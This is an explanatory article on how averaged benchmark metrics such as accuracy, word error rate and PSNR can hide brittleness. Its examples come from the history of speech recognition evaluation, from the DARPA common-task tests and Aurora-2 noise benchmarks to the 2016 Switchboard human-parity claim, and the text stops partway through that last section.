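# How Average Scores on Fixed Test Sets Hide Brittleness: Cases from Speech Recognition and Image Quality

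## What accuracy, precision, recall, word error rate and PSNR average over

A fixed test set is a collection of examples with known answers that researchers choose once and reuse to score many systems. For a speech recognizer, a program that turns audio into text, the examples are recordings with correct transcripts. For an image classifier, they are labelled photographs, and for a program that removes noise from pictures, pairs of noisy and clean images. Researchers run the system on every example, compare each output with the known answer and average the results. The resulting score is an average-case metric, so good results on some examples can offset bad results on others.

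Average scores usually come from benchmarks, which have four parts according to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025): a prediction task, a dataset with one portion reserved for evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking of systems. Every system is tested on the same examples and scored by the same rule, so strangers can compare their systems on equal terms. But a benchmark reduces each system's results to one figure, and a system with a good figure can still fail badly in a noisy room, for speakers with some accents, or on photographs unlike those in the test. How much the figure can hide depends partly on what the metric averages over, which differs among the common metrics.

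### Five metrics

Accuracy is the share of examples that a system gets right:

accuracy = correct answers / all examples

Suppose a detector for a wake word, the phrase that switches on a voice assistant, is tested on 100 audio clips, 10 of which contain the phrase. The detector flags 12 clips, and 8 of those contain it. It therefore misses 2 clips with the phrase, raises 4 false alarms and correctly ignores the other 86. Its accuracy is (8 + 86) / 100 = 94%, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 90%.

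Precision and recall leave the 86 easy clips out of the count:

precision = correctly flagged items / all flagged items = 8 / 12 ≈ 67%

recall = correctly flagged items / all truly positive items = 8 / 10 = 80%

Recall averages over the positives, which the makers of the test set fixed in advance. Precision averages over whatever the system flags, so two detectors tested on the same 100 clips can have precision scores that describe two different sets of clips. (Precision also falls when positives become rarer, even if the detector treats each kind of clip exactly as before.)

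Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for speech recognition. A program lines up the recognizer's output with the correct transcript using as few edits as possible, then counts substituted, deleted and inserted words:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "please do not send the report today" and the recognizer outputs "please do send the report to day". It has deleted "not", replaced "today" with "to" and inserted "day". That makes 3 errors over 7 words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. The rate can be much higher in real conversation. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives an example from a telephone conversation with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 correct words, a WER of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words add errors without adding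 to the denominator.

Evaluators can calculate WER for a whole test set by dividing total errors by total words, as Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a comparison of eleven systems for live dictation. WER is then an average over words, so people who talk more have more influence on it. If a recognizer transcribes a 90-word clip perfectly and makes 5 errors in a 10-word clip, the pooled WER is 5%, but the mean of the two clips' rates is 25%.

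WER also depends on which differences the evaluators ignore. Before counting errors, they usually remove fillers such as "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and put numbers in one format. Mansoor and colleagues left numbers as written, so "seven" in place of "7" counted as an error. On English read in a quiet room, the WERs they measured ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%, or from 8.8% to 22.8% when they also counted wrong capitals and punctuation.

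Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an image with a reference image, pixel by pixel. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels, and puts that on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

The peak is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in ordinary 8-bit images. If the pixels of a four-pixel image differ from the reference by 2, 0, 4 and 2, the squared differences are 4, 0, 16 and 4, the MSE is 24 / 4 = 6, and the PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(255² / 6), about 40.3 dB. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the reference, although very different patterns of pixel error can produce the same value. Researchers then commonly average the PSNRs of all the test images, so the published number is an average over pixels and then over images.

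### What a test score estimates

All five scores describe past results on one particular collection. People mostly want them for another purpose, which is to judge how a system will do on examples nobody has tried yet. The link between the two is statistical. Let ℓ stand for the error on a single example, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka define the test error of a system f as

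test error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its known answer and n the number of examples. The expected error is the average of the same quantity over an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution. "Distribution" here means the process that produced the test set, with its particular proportions: so many quiet recordings, so many noisy ones, so many speakers from each region.

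Test error is a sound estimate of expected error if the system has not learned from the test examples, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that weaker versions of each condition can be enough, though the margins of error are sometimes wider.

In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that a single accuracy figure may represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

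Even generalized accuracy covers only *similar* questions. None of the three conditions concerns the people who will use the system. Testing a recognizer on well-made recordings of audiobook readers gives a good estimate of its error rate for audiobook readers, but doesn't show how far that rate applies to speech in a kitchen with the tap running.

### The average as a weighted sum

Most test sets mix several kinds of example. Let wₖ be the share of kind k in the set and eₖ the system's average error on that kind alone, its subgroup result. Then

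average error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_K e_K

An average score depends on the system's errors and on how much weight each group of inputs gets. Accuracy weights each group by its share of the test examples, and pooled WER by its share of the words, so whoever assembled the test determines those weights. Precision weights each group by its share of the flagged items, which also depends on the system.

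The weights in an average can determine which of two recognizers scores better. In a hypothetical example, system A errs on 3% of clean speech and 40% of noisy speech, while system B errs on 5% and 10%. On a test set with 5% noisy speech, A has the lower average error, at 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 4.85% against 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25% for B. But if customers speak in noise 40% of the time, A's average error for them is 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 40 = 17.8%, and B's is 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 10 = 7%.

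| | Error on clean speech | Error on noisy speech | Average with 5% noisy speech (test set) | Average with 40% noisy speech (in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3% | 40% | 4.85% | 17.8% |
| System B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 7% |

Anyone who chose a recognizer by its test score now has about two and a half times as many errors as the rejected one would have made. The recognizers are the same in both columns, and only the weights used to average their results differ.

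Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) derive the general rule in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, a study of models that make predictions from tables of data. With two groups, the change in average error equals the change in the harder group's share times the gap between the two groups' errors. Here, noisy speech's share rises by 35 percentage points. A's gap is 37 points, so its average error rises by 0.35 × 37 = 12.95 points. B's gap is 5 points, so its average error rises by 1.75 points. With more groups, the change is at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest group errors.

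The two averages are equal when noisy speech makes up 6.25% of the total, and the test set had 5%. A test set with slightly more noisy speech would have put B first, but readers could not have known this from the published scores.

A reader also can't work out the gap in error between clean and noisy speech from the average. If 5% of the speech is noisy, an overall error of 4.85% could come from a system that never errs on noisy speech, or from one that errs on 97% of noisy speech and none of the clean speech.

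An average ranks two systems reliably when one has the lower error in every group, because that system then has the lower average however the groups are weighted. The order can reverse only if each system is better in some group. If the systems that do best on clean speech also do best in noise, the test average still gives their correct order under conditions quite unlike the test, even if every individual score gets worse.

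Real systems sometimes swap ranks, or nearly do. Mansoor and colleagues measured nearly equal WERs on quiet English for Zoom's Scribe (7.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe (7.3%), but on whispered English the WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%. One person read all the messages and whispered only 16 of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 52 points), but there is little doubt that it exists for that reader.

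### More examples of the same kind

A natural response to doubts about a test score is to ask for a bigger test set. That cures one problem. Part of the difference between test error and expected error is luck: another draw of examples would have contained a few more hard ones or a few fewer. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

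standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed error (or the accuracy, which gives the same result) and n the number of independent examples. With 5% error on 10,000 examples this is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), about 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. A million examples would shrink the standard error to 0.022 points.

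That calculation assumes the test examples are independent, but they often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for the clusters made the standard error three times as large. The problem is severe in speech recognition, because a recognizer that gets one word wrong is much more likely to get its neighbours wrong, and all the words in a recording share a voice and a room. Ten thousand words from twenty people therefore give a much less precise estimate than ten thousand independent examples would.

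Enlarging a test set does not show how a system performs in conditions the set lacks. On 10,000 clean clips, system A's error rate is 3%, plus or minus 0.17 points. On a million clean clips, it is 3%, plus or minus 0.017 points. Neither result reflects its 40% error rate in noise. A hasty reader may take the narrow interval as evidence of how the system performs in general use. Mansoor and colleagues guard against this misreading by stating that their English intervals describe variation across messages and not across speakers, because their recordings have only one speaker.

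More data of the same kind can make people surer of the wrong choice. On 10,000 examples, 5% of them noisy, A leads B by 0.40 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.31 points, so the lead could easily be chance, and a cautious buyer would call it a tie. On 100,000 examples, the standard error falls to about 0.10 points and the lead becomes statistically significant. A is then correctly identified as better for a population with 5% noisy speech, but it is still the wrong product for the customers.

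### How a failure drops out of the score

A serious failure can leave an average almost untouched for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

If a condition is absent from the test set, its weight in the sum is zero, and the system could fail on every such example without changing the score. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes a speech recognizer whose training and test sets include few or no British speakers. Its average accuracy is high but drops sharply once the product becomes popular in the United Kingdom. If the test set has no British speakers, re-analyzing the old results cannot reveal the problem, so someone has to record British speakers.

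If the test includes a *few* British speakers, the results contain the failure, but the average dilutes it. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explains that average accuracy reacts more strongly to mistakes on large groups than on small ones, so it can stay high while accuracy for a minority is low. Scoring the small group separately fixes this, but the examples must be labelled by group and the group must be big enough to measure. A larger test set helps in this case. If 5% of the clips are noisy, a set of 1,000 contains 50 noisy clips, and A's 40% error on them has a standard error of about 7 points. A set of 10,000 contains 500 noisy clips, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

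Test sets often come from the same collection as the training data, so a group that is rare in both has little weight in the score and gives the system few examples to learn from. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small ones the remaining 10%. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, the model's mean accuracy was about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. A test set with the same 90:10 mix as the training data would have given the two small groups, which most needed attention, only 10% of the weight in the average.

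The last reason is that even when the test set includes a bad output, the metric counts it the same as a trivial slip. In the sentence about the report, deleting "not" reverses the instruction and deleting "the" doesn't change the meaning, yet each counts as one error in seven words. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) makes the same contrast between a missing filler word and a missing negation. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that transcribing the name "Patrick" as "Patricia" gives the same WER as transcribing it as "playing", which is not a name.

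WER also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered. A WER of 9% on an eleven-sentence dictation could mean one wrong word in every eleven, as Mansoor and colleagues observe, or ten perfect sentences and one missing sentence. The speaker will probably notice scattered misspellings, but nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

For years researchers scored image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by counting a prediction as correct if the official label was among the system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". Under this rule, a system is correct if it guesses that breed along with tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but wrong if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture shows a dog on a street and all five of those guesses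 are sensible.

Reporting separate scores for each group does not fix a metric that weights all errors equally, because each score still uses the same weights. Evaluators would have to weight errors by how serious they are, which depends on how the system is used. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* reports broad agreement that a score should give a word like "Tuesday" more weight than one like "of", but no agreement on a weighting that would suit every application. Equal weights are crude, but they persist partly because there is no agreed alternative and everyone can apply them in the same way.

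### Distribution shift and brittleness

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it receives later. In a milder form, which Kim and colleagues call subpopulation shift, only the proportions of the different kinds of input change, as in the example of systems A and B. Anyone who knows the error for each subgroup can use the weighted sum to predict the effect exactly. In a harsher form, the system faces conditions that the test never included, such as a new language or microphone, and the sum then has a term that nobody has measured. The relation between inputs and right answers can also change. *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives the example of a model whose house price predictions become wrong because of inflation, even though the houses are the same.

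A model is brittle when a change in the input that should matter little makes it perform much worse. In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) writes that machine learning models are often brittle on production data, the inputs they receive in real use, despite high accuracy on benchmarks. Groh attributes this partly to incomplete benchmarks.

Brittleness is a property of a system, separate from any shift in its data. When noisy speech rose from 5% to 40% of the input, A and B underwent the same shift, but A's average score worsened far more. A already had a 40% error rate on noisy speech when it outscored B on the test, and the shift only gave that error more weight in the average.

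Deciding whether a given loss counts as brittleness requires an outside standard for what "should matter little". For speech, that standard is usually human listeners. A recognizer is brittle if it loses every third word over the hum of a fan while people in the room follow the conversation easily, but not if it misses a sentence that a passing train drowned out for everyone.

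## Speech recognizers of the 1980s and 1990s: progress on shared tests, failure in noise

Critics were comparing speech recognizers with human listeners before researchers had a shared way to score the recognizers. In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, attacked the whole field in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2019) summarizes the letter and has the same title.

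Pierce argued partly from the example of a loud train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. The native speakers hear only part of it and constantly guess the rest from what they know of the language. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recognizer would need roughly the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker, which nobody was close to building. In the same letter, Pierce attacked the field's methods, calling the work a deception and arguing that researchers had spent a great deal of money and time without gaining any basic, certain knowledge.

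The recognizers of the time used analogue filters and logic circuits to pick out formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels. Their builders had no common test with which to answer Pierce's charge. Kenneth Church recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that evaluation was not yet an established practice even in the late 1970s, when he was in graduate school.

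Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research after Pierce's letter and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher visiting from the Japanese telephone company NTT began working on it. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticisms for a wider funding winter in speech and language research. The winter ended in the mid-1980s, when Charles Wayne started a new programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Wayne's selling point was evaluation, which Church describes as "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church thinks no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

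### The common task

In what became known as the common task method, DARPA set one problem for all the laboratories it funded. Each laboratory received the same recordings for developing its system. A neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), chose the test recordings, supplied the scoring software and compared the results. The laboratories then discussed the results at a joint meeting.

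The details of the shared tests took several rounds to settle. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) describes how the Bureau ran the first rounds. In March 1987 the research company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers. About a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. Only BBN's system had learned the voices of its test speakers in advance, so nobody could rank the two systems.

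The laboratories also wrote words differently. BBN's system output "San Diego" as two words, while the official transcripts had it as one. Carnegie Mellon's sometimes printed "CITRUS-1", a label for one pronunciation of "citrus". A laboratory scoring its own system had an incentive not to count such outputs as errors. The Bureau collected scoring programs from several laboratories, combined their best features into a single program and sent it to everybody.

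By June 1988 all systems were tested on the same 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers. The Bureau held back other recordings for future tests. Eight of the 12 test speakers also appeared in recordings that laboratories might have used for training, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set of recordings from 72 other speakers.

The 1987 rounds had also included live tests, in which visitors spoke directly to the machines at BBN and Carnegie Mellon. Error rates were comparable to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than those for some of the highly experienced speakers whom laboratories used in their demonstrations. A neutral test could correct the flattering impression such demonstrations gave. But live tests needed special equipment and a lot of travel, and the organizers dropped them in 1988. From then on, they tested the machines only on a fixed collection of recordings.

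In the abstract of a 2011 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman traces most of DARPA's speech and language research since 1987 to this scheme. It began as a safeguard against fraud, but Liberman says it also helped researchers communicate, let them explore many solutions to the same problem, and, above all, made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. A newcomer could show that a method was better by testing it on the same data as everyone else.

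In *Human Language Technology*, Liberman and Wayne credit not only testing but also DARPA's ambitious numerical targets and multiyear funding, larger datasets, faster computers and better machine learning. These all arrived together, so the history can't show how much of the progress came from testing. Wayne also ran the programme they are assessing.

Error rates on shared tests fell substantially, and a funding agency could follow a decade of research through one number a year. The first widely used task, Resource Management, consisted of spoken queries to a naval database with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best word error rate on this task fell from about 20% to 3.6% over roughly four years. The organizers then moved to harder material, and error rates fell there too. On radio and television news, the lowest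 error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a single year, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

### What the test makers knew about their limits

David Pallett, who ran the Bureau's tests, had been cautious about such numbers from the start. In *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers* (1985), he held that nobody could yet specify definitive tests of a recognizer's performance. Researchers could still get useful benchmark data from well-documented tests on widely available recordings, but could predict only to a limited extent how a recognizer would do elsewhere.

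The 1988 notes show some of the reasons. All 12 test speakers had university degrees and read prepared sentences aloud. The Bureau's staff usually took a block of consecutive sentences from each speaker's tape instead of sampling at random, which mattered because speakers tended to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end. For one 1987 test, the staff also deliberately reused 40 sentences on which BBN's system had made errors before, which lowered the average.

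The scoring program was also biased. It looks for the fewest possible edits, so when the output is mostly wrong, it finds chance matches and counts several real errors as one. Pallett reports a simulation by Hunt of a very poor recognizer, with 100 inserted words and 26.9 deleted words per 100 spoken. The scoring program counted only 73.2 insertions and 0.16 deletions, which lowered the total from about 181 errors per 100 words to about 154. For a good recognizer the bias was very small, and a true insertion rate of 2.54% was measured as 2.46%. WER is therefore most accurate when a system works well, and can understate how badly it fails.

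The 3.6% error rate on Resource Management also depended heavily on the task. The recognizer used a grammar, which listed the words that could follow each word and so cut the choices at each point to the equivalent of about 60. Without the grammar, the best recognizer's error rate was 17%. Such a grammar suited naval queries built from a few sentence patterns, but most speech is less regular.

### People and machines on similar recordings

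In a paper, Lippmann, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, asked how close this progress had brought machines to human performance. He collected published results on six sets of recordings, from single digits to telephone conversations, and compared the lowest machine error rate on each with the lowest human one. Most of the listeners heard recordings from the same collection as the machines.

| Material | Machine error | Human error |
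|---|---|---|
| Digit strings in quiet (share of strings with an error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Spoken letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management queries | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Newspaper sentences in car noise, 10 dB | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Business news, close-talking microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap desk microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

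The machines made more errors than human listeners in every comparison. Whether they were also brittle depends on how much accuracy the machines and the listeners each lost when conditions changed. Three of the comparisons measured this.

In the car noise test, speakers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in a quiet room, and engineers then added noise recorded in a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. Recognizers that made no allowance for the noise got more than 40% of the words wrong at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, where the speech has ten times the energy of the noise, and also at the milder level of 16 dB. The 12.8% in the table came from a system that first analyzed a few seconds of the noise alone. It then processed each sentence twice, once to adjust its stored sound patterns to the noise and once to recognize the words. So engineers could remove much of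 the loss, at least for a steady noise they had already encountered.

The human figures come from *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues at Mississippi State University. Twelve listeners transcribed 113 sentences spread over the noise conditions, replaying them as often as they liked. Their error rate was 1.0% without noise, 0.8% at 22 dB and at 16 dB, and 1.1% at 10 dB. One word changed the error rate by about 0.05 points, so these differences mean little. Noise that made an unadapted recognizer fail had no measurable effect on the listeners, so the recognizer was clearly brittle by the standard of human hearing.

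At a lower SNR, error rates were high even with adaptation. Lippmann cites an experiment with isolated digits, a vocabulary of only ten words, in which all the recognizers had error rates of about 2% in quiet. At 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the speech, the rate rose to almost 100% without adaptation and was still 40% with the best adaptation method. Two human listeners had error rates below 1% throughout. Nobody could have predicted the recognizers' error rates in noise from the 2% in quiet.

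The microphone comparison tested a change that most users would hardly notice. Speakers read business news in an office while a close-talking microphone and a second microphone recorded them simultaneously. The best system's error rate was 6.6% with the close-talking microphone and about 24% with a cheap one on a desk stand, even though the system used extensive methods to adapt to different microphones. Each speaker had only one of three second microphones, so part of the difference may come from which speakers used the cheap one. That part can't be large, because listeners to the same recordings found those speakers only slightly harder to understand.

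The last comparison, an experiment by Mitch Weintraub that Lippmann reports, changed only the manner of speaking. People held spontaneous telephone-style conversations and later read the transcripts of those conversations aloud. The recognizer got 52.6% of the words wrong in the spontaneous versions and 28.8% in the read ones. The words were the same both times, so unfamiliar vocabulary or odd grammar can't explain the gap of nearly 24 points. It came from the delivery. This was awkward for a field that had reported most of its progress on people reading aloud, since hardly anyone reads to a telephone. (Conversational speech later became a standard test too, and in 2016 researchers claimed to have matched people on it.)

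### How fair was the comparison?

Lippmann points out that the machine column in the table overstates how well machines performed, because it shows the best recognizer for each collection and no single recognizer could have achieved all those scores. Developers tuned each one to its own test by limiting the vocabulary, choosing a suitable grammar, adjusting the noise adaptation and training on similar recordings. A system tuned for one collection generally did worse on the others, sometimes much worse. A customer who wanted one recognizer for both the office and the car would have had to accept a higher error rate in at least one of them.

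The human error rates are also flattering, because experimenters let people listen repeatedly, corrected their spelling of names and sometimes took a majority vote among three listeners. Lippmann estimates that either the voting or the spelling corrections could halve the human error rate. For example, the 0.8% for the cheap microphone comes from a majority vote. Deshmukh and colleagues report that individual listeners had an error rate of 2.2% with that microphone and 1.5% with the close-talking one. Without spelling corrections, human errors in the car noise test roughly doubled, to about 2.1%, but were still almost the same at every noise level. The corrections therefore affect the size of people's lead over the recognizers, but hardly affect the finding that noise did not make people less accurate.

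On quiet read speech, the human lead was sometimes much smaller than in the table. In a separate study of newspaper sentences, native listeners had a WER of 2.6% and three recognizers averaged 12.6%. But a fourth recognizer, designed for American speakers, had a WER of 5.2% on the American sentences, only twice the human rate. Someone who saw only that result could reasonably have thought machines were about to catch up.

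These experiments also bear on Pierce's theory that people hear little and guess the rest. Context clearly helps. In the newspaper study, Dutch listeners who were less fluent in English made almost three times as many errors as native listeners. But people also did well when they couldn't guess the words from context. In one experiment Lippmann describes, listeners heard random words in the frame "The ___ ___ told the ___ ___" and missed only 2% of them, while the best recognizer working without a grammar had a 17% error rate. Lippmann concluded that people were better at recognizing the sounds themselves, and that recognizers relied on grammar to make up for recognizing sounds poorly. However, listeners heard the nonsense sentences in quiet, so the result doesn't rule out Pierce's explanation of the noisy train.

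Most of this evidence came from the evaluation programme itself, which paid for experiments on where its yearly figures stopped applying. DARPA organized its tests as "hubs and spokes", according to *Evaluation of Text and Speech Systems* (2007), edited by Dybkjær and colleagues. The car noise sentences were Spoke 10 of the 1994 evaluation, and the microphone recordings were a hub, or main test, in 1995.

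### Aurora-2 and acoustic mismatch

Around 2000, Aurora, a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, created a shared test focused on noise. Telephone companies wanted a standard method for phones to extract the useful features of speech and send them to a central recognizer. People would use these phones in the street and on trains, so the group needed to compare candidate methods in noise. Its dataset, Aurora-2, became the most popular test of its kind.

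Droppo and Acero (2008), in *Environmental Robustness*, a chapter of the *Springer Handbook of Speech Processing*, explain the construction. The group began with an existing collection of people reading strings of English digits into a close-talking microphone. They reduced the sound to telephone quality and mixed in recorded noise at levels from 20 dB down to −5 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech. There are three test sets:

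- Set A has noise from a subway, a crowd of voices, a car and an exhibition hall.
- Set B has noise from a restaurant, a street, an airport and a railway station.
- Set C has subway and street noise, and also passes the sound through a different filter, as a change of microphone or telephone line would.

Developers can train a recognizer on clean digits only, or on a mixture of clean digits and digits in set A's kinds of noise. The second option is called multi-condition training, and set B tests whether its benefit extends to noises the developers did not anticipate. An earlier version of the data had no such test. ISLRN's catalogue entry, *AURORA Project Database 2.0*, lists mismatched noise, altered filtering and a clean training set among the additions in the new version.

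The standard recognizer in the handbook chapter, when trained on clean speech, gets 99.62% of clean digits right, which is about one error in 260 digits. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it makes over 14 times as many errors, so more than one digit in 20 is wrong. Few people would think of 20 dB as noisy, since the speech has a hundred times the energy of the noise. Someone reading out a 16-digit card number would usually have it recognized correctly the first time in quiet, but would often have to repeat it at 20 dB.

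Droppo and Acero attribute the fall to acoustic mismatch. A recognizer of this type cuts sound into short slices and describes the shape of each slice's spectrum with a few numbers, called cepstral coefficients. During training it learns which values usually go with which speech sounds. It then picks the sounds whose learned values best fit new input. Noise changes the values. The chapter plots the distribution of one coefficient for clean and for moderately noisy speech, and the two look strikingly different. The recognizer is therefore comparing noisy input with patterns that no longer apply, and it will often choose the wrong digit even when a person can hear the right one.

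Some kinds of mismatch are easy to remove. A different microphone acts roughly like a fixed filter. Because the coefficients come from the logarithm of the spectrum, the filter adds the same amount h to every slice. If xₜ is the original value in slice t, the recognizer receives

yₜ = xₜ + h

The average over the whole utterance also rises by h, so subtracting the average cancels it:

yₜ − mean(y) = (xₜ + h) − (mean(x) + h) = xₜ − mean(x)

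This method, cepstral mean normalization, reduced errors on Aurora-2 by about 30% at best. It works for many microphones and telephone lines but fails in rooms with long echoes. Background noise is harder to correct because it adds energy before the recognizer takes the logarithm, so the change in each slice depends on how loud the speech is at that moment. A quiet "f" changes far more than a loud vowel, so no single subtraction can correct both.

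Multi-condition training instead changes what the recognizer learns. In Droppo and Acero's results, it greatly improved accuracy in noise, including the unfamiliar noises of set B. Accuracy on clean digits fell slightly because the recognizer learned broader patterns for each sound, which overlapped more. On a test with only clean speech, the more robust recognizer would have scored lower.

### The Aurora-2 average

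Researchers usually compared their Aurora-2 results by a single average. *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database* (Droppo, Deng and Acero, 2001) gives both the average and the full results behind it. SPLICE cleans up noisy speech features. It learns its corrections from pairs of clean and noisy versions of the same recording, and here the noisy versions contained the noises of set A. The recognizer differs from the one in the handbook chapter, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER.

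| Noise level | Accuracy, multi-condition training | Accuracy, clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.67% | 99.02% |
| 20 dB | 97.77% | 97.95% |
| 15 dB | 96.10% | 96.02% |
| 10 dB | 93.00% | 91.56% |
| 5 dB | 83.92% | 80.04% |
| 0 dB | 60.97% | 53.44% |
| −5 dB | 24.54% | 20.48% |
| Reported average | 86.35% | 83.80% |

The reported average gives equal weight to the five noise levels from 20 dB to 0 dB. It excludes clean speech, which keeps easy examples from raising the score, and −5 dB, where the system with multi-condition training gets three words in four wrong. Averaging all seven rows of the table would give that system about 79.3% instead of 86.35%. The five-level average is a reasonable convention, but it hides a drop from almost 98% accuracy in light noise to about 61% at 0 dB. It also hides differences between types of noise. At 0 dB, the same system got 79% of the digits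 right in subway noise and 44% in street noise.

People can cope with most of this range. Listeners in Lippmann's review recognized digits almost perfectly at 0 dB, and another group did so at −3 dB. A recognizer that gets two digits in five wrong at 0 dB is failing at a task people find easy, but the average makes this look like a moderate weakness.

The training method with the higher average accuracy is also the better one for noisy places. Multi-condition training is 2.55 points more accurate on average, and more accurate at every tested signal-to-noise ratio from 15 dB down. Clean training is slightly more accurate at 20 dB and in silence, where it makes about a quarter fewer errors.

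The same study contains an even clearer case of good and bad results cancelling out. With multi-condition training, adding SPLICE changed the overall error rate by less than 0.3% of its original value. It reduced errors by 22.6% on set A, whose noises it had learned, and by 17.2% on set C, but increased them by 30.9% on set B, which had four unfamiliar noises. In street and airport noise the increase was more than 50%. Droppo and colleagues named unfamiliar noise as the main obstacle to their method, which they could see because Aurora-2 had a separate set for it.

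Droppo and Acero report that methods successful on Aurora-2, which mixes speech and noise digitally, generally also did well on Aurora-3, a collection of digits in four other languages with noise from real cars. They conclude that digital mixing is adequate for evaluation. The tests' small vocabulary was a more serious limit, because some methods that worked on digits failed or became impractically slow with thousands of words.

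Aurora's next test, Aurora-4, therefore used newspaper sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Hirsch (2001) set out the plan in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*. Parihar and Picone examined the results of the 2002 competition in *Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluations*. The competition's final score was an average of averages, over 14 test conditions, two training sets and two sound qualities. The baseline had an error rate of 50.3%. A group led by Qualcomm reached 37.5%, and one led by Motorola won with 34.5%.

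Here the average ranked the two competitors correctly. With clean training, Motorola's method had fewer errors in all 14 conditions, so no weighting of those conditions could have reversed the order. To check whether the result depended on the recognizer's settings, Parihar and Picone tuned the recognizer separately for each method, and Motorola's lead grew. But the average understated that lead in unfamiliar noise, because it gave equal weight to the results with noisy training, where the two methods were nearly tied.

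On clean speech through the same microphone as in training, the baseline had an error rate of 15.4%, slightly better than the 17.1% of Qualcomm's method, but the difference may be chance because the test had only 166 sentences. Through a second microphone, the baseline's error rate rose to 36.6% and Qualcomm's to 27.5%.

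## The 2016 claim of human parity on Switchboard, and the speakers it did not cover

Telephone conversation was the hardest material in Lippmann's 1997 comparison, where the best recognizer got 43% of the words wrong and people about 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their newest recognizer made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of calls.

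The calls came from a NIST evaluation held in 2000. In the Switchboard part of the test set, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has 40 main speakers and a little over 21,000 words, and the two together last less than four hours.

Xiong and colleagues could trace the familiar 4% figure for human error only to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week the team added the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed out each recording, and a second listened to it and corrected mistakes. Both the transcribers and the recognizer received short segments from one side of a call, which kept the speakers apart but removed much of the context.

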